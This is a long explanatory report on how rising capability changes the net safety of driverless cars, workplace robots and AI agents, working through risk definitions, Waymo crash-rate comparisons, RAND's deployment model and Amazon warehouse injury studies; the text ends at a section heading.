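# How rising capability changes the hazards of robots, vehicles and AI software, and how to judge net safety

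## What net safety means and how capability affects it

Net safety is the change in total expected harm when a machine, or a better version of one, takes over a task. It includes the hazards that the change removes, adds, or shifts from some people to others. Risk analysts developed much of the vocabulary for discussing it in their work on road traffic and nuclear power. Net safety now matters for three kinds of machine whose abilities are growing fast: driverless cars, robots that work near people, and AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools over many steps to complete a task.

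A more capable machine makes fewer of its predecessor's mistakes, but it can also fail in new ways, and its owners tend to give it more work, harder tasks and less supervision. It can therefore have a lower error rate without being safer overall. To judge net safety, we need to add up the harm, which requires some definitions.

### The terms

*Capability* is the range and difficulty of the tasks a machine can carry out. A robot that could only lift sealed boxes off a pallet gains capability when it can also pick a loose bottle out of a bin. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a capability always applies "in specific conditions". A car that can handle dry city streets may not be able to handle them in snow.

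A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm sweeping through a space where someone might stand. *Risk* is how likely the harm is, combined with how bad it would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference with an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone crossing it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth. Similarly, a fence around the robot arm reduces the risk, even though the moving arm is still a hazard.

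Software has hazards in the same sense. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that advanced AI models are safe, counts goal misspecification as one, where the objective only roughly matches what the developer wanted. For example, a program told only to free up disk space might delete the only backup.

*Exposure* is how much people use the system: miles for a car, hours for a robot, tasks for an agent. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on electrical and electronic faults, uses the word differently, to grade a vehicle's exposure to a particular driving situation (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, *Risk Management Core*, 2024). *Severity* is how much harm one event does. A driverless taxi that scrapes a parked car and one that runs down a cyclist have each had one crash, but the second crash did more harm.

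The *baseline* is what a system is compared with. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the driverless taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, with human drivers in the same areas and years. This is a natural baseline, but the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive person. The baseline also changes over time. *Trilateral Impact Assessment Framework for Automation in Road Transportation* (Innamaa, Smith and colleagues, 2018) noted that some ordinary cars already partly steer or brake for themselves, so traffic with no automation exists only in theory or in the past. For AI models, the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

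Given a baseline, net safety is the harm a system prevents minus the harm it causes. Suppose a hospital's delivery robots prevent ten back strains a year among porters and cause two sprained ankles. If a strain and a sprain are about equally bad, the net benefit is eight injuries avoided a year.

### The expected-harm sum

Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, wrote the expected number of people injured on the roads as a product of three things: exposure, accidents per unit of exposure, and injuries per accident. European guidance on automated vehicles, Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, still names the same three factors. Most machines have more than one hazard, so the general version adds them up:

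expected harm = exposure × the total, over all hazards, of (frequency × severity)

In symbols, H = E × (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ), where H is harm, E is exposure, f is the number of events of each kind per unit of exposure, and s is the harm per event. Nilsson complained that analysts very often calculate a rate and then leave out the exposure figure. This matters because harm per mile and harm per year can move in opposite directions.

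Greater capability can change every term. Familiar failures become rarer. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, though the Waymo rate is based on only two such crashes.

Greater capability also makes new failures possible, so a net safety estimate must include risks that were previously zero. A factory can usually make a fixed robot arm safe by cutting its power, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. According to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. BSI, the British standards body, notes that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover machines that must actively balance. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has a draft standard for them. Salem and colleagues note that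 a safety function can also create new risk if it behaves incorrectly.

Greater capability can make accidents more or less severe. A car that brakes earlier hits with less force. But a car that moves from city streets to freeways as it becomes more capable makes its remaining errors at higher speeds, which raise both the number of crashes and the harm in each.

If the crash rate stays constant, crashes also increase in proportion to the miles driven. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million driverless miles and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

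People change their behaviour as well. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free highway assistant that needs constant supervision is steering. Bystanders adapt too. Innamaa and colleagues mention pedestrians who might jump in front of an automated car for fun, to make it stop. The behavioural offset, which is how much of a safety gain such changes cancel, has to be measured.

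Kulmala (2010), in *Ex-ante assessment of the safety effects of intelligent transport systems*, sorted these effects into nine mechanisms to avoid missing any or counting them twice. Innamaa and colleagues later adapted the mechanisms to automated driving. Their list also covers changes in the routes people take and in whether they go by car.

A hypothetical machine shows how the effects combine. The old version has one hazard that causes 10 events per million hours, each of severity 1. The new version cuts these to 2 per million hours but adds a different failure, of severity 10, that happens once per million hours. Owners like the new version and use it for twice as many hours.

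| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 1 million | 2 million | +100% |
| Old hazard, events per million hours (severity 1) | 10 | 2 | −80% |
| New hazard, events per million hours (severity 10) | 0 | 1 | new |
| All events per million hours | 10 | 3 | −70% |
| Harm per million hours | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Total harm | 10 | 24 | +140% |

So events per hour fall by 70%, harm per hour rises by 20% and total harm rises by 140%. All three figures are correct, but the manufacturer would quote the fall in events and a worried neighbour would quote the rise in total harm. The result depends heavily on how severe the new failure is. If its severity were below 8, harm per hour would have fallen. If it were below 3, total harm would also have fallen, even with double the hours.

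The new failure may also take a long time to appear. Nilsson treats accidents as rare random events that roughly follow a Poisson distribution. On that assumption, the new machine has about a 37% chance of running for its first million hours without a severe event. Anyone checking the record then would expect to find two minor events, down from ten, and would conclude that harm had fallen by 80%.

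Kaplan and Garrick called multiplying frequency by severity misleading because, for a single scenario, it equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor accident. They preferred to show the whole curve, which gives the probability of at least each level of damage. The expected-harm sum is the average of that curve. It can show whether total harm is rising or falling, but not whether people should have to accept the risk of the most severe damage.

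### What the extra use replaces

The figure of 140% assumes that the machine's second million hours replaced no other activity. More often they replace something that also caused harm. Suppose people used to do the extra work by hand, at a harm of 20 per million hours. Then total harm was 30 before the change and is 24 after it, so the new machine has cut harm by a fifth. The expansion made people safer if the old way of doing the extra work caused harm of more than 14 per million hours. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point to critics of nuclear power, whose alternative to building reactors also needed a risk analysis.

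El Español gives Waymo's rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. As a rough estimate, a million Waymo miles therefore produce as many injury crashes as 178,000 miles of human driving. If those million miles replace more than 178,000 human-driven miles, injury crashes fall, even if the rest are new traffic.

Some robotaxi miles are certainly new. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. These empty miles replace little human driving, except perhaps the empty miles a taxi driver would have covered between fares. If each mile with a passenger replaces a mile of human driving, the share of miles that do so is around half, well above the 18% needed. The margin shrinks if many riders would otherwise have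 taken a train or stayed at home. Empty cars have the advantage that nobody is aboard to get hurt, but Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse that advantage.

### Shares and rates

Another mistake is to assume that a type of failure has become more common because its share of a shrinking total has grown. Suppose a machine has 100 failures a year, 90 of type A and 10 of type B. If an upgrade cuts type A to 10 a year and leaves type B alone, type B's share rises from 10% to 50%, even though it still occurs 10 times a year.

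Similarly, rear-end collisions make up a larger share of crashes for Waymo's driverless taxis than for human drivers, but appear to happen less often per mile. Of 64 Waymo crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which the other vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. That is 20%, against 11% for human drivers. The rate was 0.26 per million miles, 40% lower than the human rate of 0.43. With only 13 crashes, the margin of error is wide, from 65% lower to 3% higher. The share was higher because the rates of other kinds of crash were lower by a larger percentage.

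To turn a share of crashes into a crash rate, you need exposure data, such as miles driven, which is sometimes unavailable. In the same study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of crashes involving human drivers. Without knowing how many miles each drove at night, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars have particular trouble in the dark or just did more of their driving then.

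### Faults and limits of ability

Machines can do harm because something breaks or because they meet a situation they can't handle. For cars, ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a loose sensor cable or a bug that freezes the software. ISO 21448 deals with situations that are beyond the car's abilities, where it can cause a crash even though every part works as built.

One of the standard's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on the highway. Nothing has failed, but the system's perception has limited accuracy, and this sign in this place exposes the limit. An injury also requires another condition, such as a driver close behind who cannot stop in time. In other cases the specification is incomplete. For example, the designers never listed an uncommon sign, so the car has no response to it. ISO acknowledges that such limits could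 be called a kind of fault, but distinguishes them from faults because the remedies differ. Remedies for a limit include redesigning the function, restricting where it may operate, and handing control back to a person.

Limits matter more as capability grows, because each new ability has its own limit. A machine can be extremely reliable up to that limit and dangerous just past it. Automatic braking, for example, makes it possible for a car to mistake a sign for another car.

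Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars did not use freeways without a driver, so they could not cause harm there. They later began driverless freeway trips. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reported that California barred them from its freeways in November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nothing in the report suggests that a part had broken. Waymo suspended commercial freeway trips in all its markets, which is a restriction of the kind ISO lists, and continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

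The same distinction applies to software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term out-of-distribution failure for what happens when a model meets inputs, environments or tasks that its training did not include. A server crashing halfway through an agent's job is a fault. But an agent trained only on test data could wipe a live customer database, mistaking it for more test data, without any component failing.

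### Four views of the balance

One view, based mainly on driverless taxis, is that more capable vehicles remove far more harm than they add. A second, based on workplaces, is that robots mostly shift harm from some workers and tasks to others rather than remove it. A third is that better AI agents fail less often but do more damage when they fail, because people trust them with more. The fourth is that lowering total harm, the test known as positive risk balance, is not enough, because a particular risk can still be unacceptable.

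## The case that more capable vehicles reduce harm overall

Road crashes killed 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, about 108 a day, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. Many crashes begin with a driver who was looking at a phone, had been drinking, fell asleep or took a bend too fast. A driverless car can't get drunk or fall asleep, and it speeds only if its programmers let it. Optimists conclude that making a car more capable and making it safer are largely the same job, because a car that detects a cyclist earlier and predicts the cyclist's path better will hit fewer cyclists. If they are right, holding back capable cars also does harm, because people keep driving in the meantime.

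### The claim that human error causes over 90% of crashes

Supporters often cite an estimate that the "critical reason" for 94% of US crashes lay with the driver. The figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), which summarizes a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and normally gave each a single critical reason, often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. The critical reason lay with the vehicle in an estimated 2% of crashes nationally and with the surroundings, such as a slick road, in another 2%. Of the drivers' errors, 41% were failures to notice something, 33% bad decisions, 11% poor control of the car, and 7% lapses such as falling asleep.

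In the same document, NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash. Suppose a driver takes a badly signed bend too fast on a wet night. The survey's method would probably record a decision error, even if a better sign would have prevented the crash. The investigators also inspected the vehicles mainly from the outside, so they could easily have missed internal faults. Yet NHTSA later stated on a web page about the benefits of automated vehicles that 94% of serious crashes are "due to human error", as Vice's *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* reported.

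Even if the 94% figure is correct, automation would not prevent that share of crashes, because machines also make errors. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, Smith (2013) traced the claim through sources going back to 1979 and called it a good starting point for a discussion of automation that should not settle the matter. Smith also pointed out that automation moves some of the error from the driver to the designer.

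The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, estimated how many crashes would remain if every car drove itself. For *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), its researchers reviewed more than 5,000 crashes from the same NHTSA survey, assuming that the cars had perfect sensors but took the same risks as people. Such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes caused only by failures of perception and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver. The other two-thirds might still happen. Speeding, illegal manoeuvres and other choices contributed to about 40% of the crashes, and a self-driving car could still make those choices if it put its rider's wish to arrive quickly ahead of safety.

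A car's safety depends on how well and how cautiously it drives, and removing the human driver guarantees very little. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It never gets tired or drunk, but it showed only 6 of the 14 skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Showing that more capable vehicles reduce harm therefore requires evidence about particular cars on real roads, and most of that evidence concerns Waymo.

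### How the IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers

Teoh and colleagues, whose July 2026 study for the IIHS supplied several figures above, had to account for unequal reporting. Until June 2025, federal rules made operators of driverless cars report almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers leave over half of their crashes unreported, including about a third of those that injure someone.

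The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. They dropped about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or the event was not really a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. For the remaining 736, they read the narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and company name. They answered no if someone complained of pain but left the scene, and always answered yes if an airbag went off. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements.

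They judged 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%, to be reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, based on about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

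The result depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the crash narratives. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the cleaned data. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure belonged in the count would give 0.5. They also included the 39 "maybe" cases, which raises Waymo's rate. For Waymo to match the human rate, the researchers would need to have wrongly excluded 139 of the other 308 crashes, or 45%. Across all companies, federal reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the excluded crashes. If the same share applies to Waymo, adding those crashes back would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

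In the table, a ratio below 1 favours Waymo. Where the interval includes 1, the data can't settle which rate is lower.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Struck another car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
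| Side-on or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Any crash with a known, non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The pattern roughly fits the optimistic view. Waymo's advantage is largest in crashes where its own driving determines the outcome, such as hitting the car ahead or running off the road with no other vehicle involved. The advantage is smaller when another driver hits the Waymo. The paper identifies the Waymo as the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in only 10 of the 64 crashes.

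Cyclists are the only group in the table for whom Waymo's rate was higher. But three crashes are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. The federal data are also more likely than police records to include very minor contact with cyclists and pedestrians.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers. For seven more Waymo crashes, there was no record of whether anyone was hurt. Counting all seven as injury crashes, while leaving out similar human crashes, would still put Waymo's rate 72% lower.

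The advantage also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two reportable crashes, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Phoenix figure may slightly overstate Waymo's advantage, because Arizona drivers must report crashes that cause at least $300 in damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human total there includes more small crashes.

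The San Francisco comparison probably errs in the other direction. Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Scanlon and colleagues cite an analysis of an unnamed driverless fleet in San Francisco, which found that after its commercial launch the fleet drove in places where the human crash rate was over 30% above the county average.

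### Slower roads and empty cars

Waymo's cars may have had easier driving to do than the human drivers. Nearly half of their crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with 20% for humans, and the limit was unknown for another 24% of human crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for this. Slower streets probably explain part of the fall in injuries. They explain less of the fall in crashes of every severity, since cars on dense, slow city streets still have many chances to hit something.

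The study does not cover freeways, which account for 22% of the human crashes that police recorded in these areas, so its results don't show how Waymo would do on them. California's later ban is a reason not to assume that the advantage carries over. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), the state's motor vehicle department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

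Empty cars can explain only part of the gap between Waymo's injury crash rate and the human rate. Nobody was aboard the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 in which someone was riding. If all 64 crashes had led to known or possible injuries as often as the crashes of occupied cars did, about 29 would have done so, or 0.58 per million miles, which is still 61% below the human rate. Waymo adds that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that they go off 95% less often per mile than those of human-driven cars.

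### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers all 271 million of its driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a separate statistical test of deaths.

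The results for cyclists are much better here than in the IIHS study. Waymo counts 9 crashes that injured someone and involved a cyclist, against an expected 65. For pedestrians it counts 7 against 93, and for collisions between vehicles at intersections 15 against 404. The smallest percentage reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, 88 against 169, which fits the IIHS finding that other drivers still run into Waymo's cars fairly often.

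These expected numbers depend on how Waymo builds its human benchmark. It uses police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo scales up the human injury rate, but it does not adjust the rates for serious-injury and airbag crashes. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, so that a fleet working mainly downtown is compared with people driving downtown. This partly answers the objection that Waymo's cars drive on easier roads, but the weighting does not match individual streets or the time of day.

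Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Nationally, human drivers in 2022 had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

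This explains why the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles from the previous section is about two and a half times the IIHS's 1.49. Waymo's figure for its own vehicles, 0.67, is also higher than the IIHS's 0.28, partly because Waymo counts every alleged injury. The two differences nearly cancel, so both methods give a reduction of just over 80%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's advantage would be about 74%. In the comparison least favorable to Waymo, which sets its own higher figure against the IIHS's lower figure for people, Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, though the periods and cities don't match exactly.

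The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in San Francisco, where its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the Phoenix figure. The size of that reduction depends a good deal on the adjustments.

Waymo (2025) noted in its release notes that federal reporting rules also changed during the period. The change affected reports of minor scrapes most, since companies must still report every alleged injury and every airbag deployment.

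Insurance claims provide a way to check safety without police records or interpreting crash narratives. They also help address the objection that Waymo runs new cars while many people drive old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison that the insurer Swiss Re made with Waymo over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains very little of the difference.

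### Other companies

None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safer. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, and the IIHS relied on that mileage too. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes among the driverless cars of Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, but could not calculate a crash rate. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's, and Cruise's cars were somewhat more often the main contributor. The differences in these shares could reflect where Cruise drove, which was mostly San Francisco.

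*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) lacks mileage data, so it compares the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports. Consistent with the Waymo studies, it finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But a company's cars could have that mix and still crash more often than human drivers do. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that current data collection could not keep track of a large expansion.

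### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their use leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, tried to calculate how many. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

Their model, which Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, documented separately, estimates deaths year by year with and without automated cars. Users supply the assumptions: how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly people adopt automated ones, whether those cars lead to more travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model does not predict any of these things. Leaving out extra travel, the central calculation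 for one year is roughly:

lives saved = deaths if people drove every mile × share of miles automated × reduction in deaths per mile

With 39,345 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of all miles would save about 39 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save about 28,000. The early cars therefore save few lives directly. Releasing them early helps mainly by making the cars common and very safe sooner.

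RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then reach 80% of miles faster, in 30 years, but save 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 such scenarios, early release saved more lives in the short term in most cases, and waiting never saved more in the long term.

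The result depends on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might do little harm if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but said such conditions "seem implausible". The model also left out hacking, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded the driverless-vehicle company Nuro and said he had no influence on the report.

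Waymo's record since then casts doubt on that assumption. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises an earlier Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo had therefore passed the 75% mark, at least for injuries, after driving about two miles for every million that Americans drive in a year, which is about 3.3 trillion miles in total. RAND's thresholds are for deaths, and injuries are an imperfect substitute. Still, Waymo seems to have made most of its gains before its cars were common.

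There is also little sign that the next 260 million miles made the cars dramatically safer. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% at 7.1 million miles and is 82% now, though the fleet has moved into new cities and busier districts, which may hide some improvement. For serious injuries, Waymo put the reduction at 92% after about 170 million miles and 94% after about 221 million, and the latest figure is 95%. With so few serious crashes, those differences could be chance. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, which could also be chance.

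On the other hand, RAND's warning that major improvement before release might take a long time has held up rather well. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020. Driving on public roads made the safety gain measurable. When the report came out, Kalra said that nobody yet knew how to show that a car had reached a given level of safety. The record therefore supports releasing cars on a small scale and measuring the results more than it supports selling cars to everyone once they are 10% better.

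RAND's recommendation was closer to that than readers might infer from its headline numbers. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the researchers as saying that "a middle ground" might save the most lives. Kalra reasoned that a backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry. A fatal crash in 2018 helped end Uber's programme, and Cruise stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept growing.

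Supporters of wider use can now make a simpler argument than RAND's. If a car already has about 80% fewer injury crashes, delaying its use leads to avoidable injuries even if the car never improves. In *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, said that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags. Airbags are a fair precedent. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags killed 320 people up to 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017, while engineers kept correcting the early designs.

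Waymo calculated that its cars, driving just over 4 million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash about every 8 days. If only half of those miles replace human driving, because the cars drive the rest empty, they prevent closer to one every 18 days. A six-month halt would then lead to about 10 more serious-injury crashes, assuming that passengers went back to cars with human drivers. No one can make the same calculation for a company that keeps its mileage private, since there is no public evidence that its cars have passed even RAND's 10% mark.

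## The case that robots at work move harm instead of removing it

A driverless taxi takes over a driver's whole job, but a workplace robot usually takes over part of a job and leaves a person to do the rest. A warehouse worker who used to walk between shelves now stands at one station while robots bring the shelves over, and a former welder loads parts for a welding arm and climbs in when it jams. Sceptics argue that the leftover job has its own dangers, because employers set its pace to suit the machine and give people whatever the machine can't do yet. Injuries then change form or shift to other people, such as mechanics and temporary staff. If the sceptics are right, a company could automate its most dangerous task and its workers could still get hurt about as much as before.

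### The Amazon warehouse study

The most detailed evidence comes from Amazon, which runs warehouses both with and without robots. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) analysed yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries, defined as those that made workers miss days of work, were 40% less common at warehouses with robots, but non-severe injuries were 77% more common.

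The fall in severe injuries is easy to explain. Anway, a Harvard law student who summarised several investigations of Amazon, wrote that workers at warehouses without robots often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete, carrying goods. Robots have largely ended these long walks. George Mason University, Greenwood's employer, says in its article about the study, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, that robots also do much of the heavy lifting.

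The researchers mainly blame pace and repetition for the rise in non-severe injuries. A person who no longer walks between shelves can handle far more items. Carrier Management (2020) reported that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour at traditional warehouses and as many as 400 at robotic ones. Candace Dixon, whose case Anway describes, had to put a new item on a rack every 11 seconds, squatting for the heavy ones and climbing a stepladder for the high shelves. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, Dixon had bulging discs and chronic back pain. In 2015 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, warned a robotic Amazon warehouse in New Jersey about repeated bending and about standing for shifts of up to 10 hours.

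The researchers also tested whether pace was to blame. They compared sprains and strains, which hard or repetitive work tends to cause, with other injuries such as cuts and fractures. Sprains and strains increased more at robotic warehouses than at older ones during rushes such as Prime Day and Black Friday. This comparison is fairly convincing because any lasting difference between the two kinds of warehouse, such as the age of the building, cancels out. Rush periods do affect robotic sites differently, but the comparison can't show that pace accounts for the whole 77%.

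Workers' accounts are mixed. The researchers read thousands of online posts. People at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than work at an older site, but they also described targets two or three times as high and work so repetitive that some burned out or "zoned out".

Managers set the pace, as Anway points out. Amazon could have kept the robots and set lower targets, or moved people between tasks during a shift. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the robots and the way Amazon used them, and another employer might get the first effect without the second. But faster work is much of the reason companies buy robots, so a forecast that assumes they will give up that speed is optimistic.

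Whether injury rates rise or fall also depends on the exposure measure. If a worker handles twice as many items an hour and has 77% more non-severe injuries over the same hours, injuries per item fall by about a tenth. Amazon could fairly say that handling each parcel now causes less harm, but the worker faces a higher risk of a strain for each hour worked.

### Why other analyses found more serious injuries

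Journalists and unions studying the same company, Amazon, reported that robots made serious injuries more common. Reveal, a US investigative news outlet, found that the rate of serious injuries from 2016 to 2019 was 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others, according to Engadget. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put the 2019 rate at robotic sites at 7.9 per 100 workers, which Anway reports was more than 54% above the rate elsewhere.

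Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "serious". Reveal's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, defines a serious injury as one that leads to days off or job restrictions. The official US measure is similar, covering cases that involve "days away from work, job restriction, or transfer", according to *Worker Safety and Health*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO). Ravindran and colleagues counted a case as non-severe if Amazon had moved the worker to light duty, so a wrist injury that puts a warehouse worker on light duty for a month is serious by Reveal's definition but non-severe in the academic study.

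Suppose a warehouse starts with 100 injuries that keep people at home and 100 that put them on light duty, and that robots cut the first group by 40% and raise the second by 77%. The academic study would record a 40% fall in severe injuries. Reveal would count 200 serious injuries before and 237 after, a rise of 18%. If light-duty injuries were three times as common as those with days off, Reveal's count would rise by 48%, close to what it reported. Different definitions can therefore explain why the two results point in opposite directions, but they explain the whole gap only if light-duty injuries greatly outnumber those with days off.

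The press and union figures compare average injury rates at warehouses with and without robots, which may also differ in size, in the goods they handle or in how busy they are. Reveal also reported that the serious injury rate at the warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. But Amazon's overall rate rose by 33% between 2016 and 2019, so some of the increase at Tracy might have happened anyway. The academic study has a similar weakness, because Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses to automate.

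All these analyses rely on injuries that Amazon recorded. Type Investigations' *Off the Books* (2019) quotes a former safety manager who said his boss pressed him to help justify classifying injuries as not needing an official record. Amazon denied a similar allegation. Missing records would distort the comparison only if robotic sites and other sites underreported injuries to different degrees.

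A more specific worry is that employers may move injured people to light duty instead of sending them home, which lowers the severe count and raises the non-severe count without preventing any injuries. But if the two kinds were equally common at first, moving 40% of the severe cases would raise non-severe cases by only 40%. It could produce the full 77% rise only if severe injuries had been about twice as common.

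### How much a severe injury has to count

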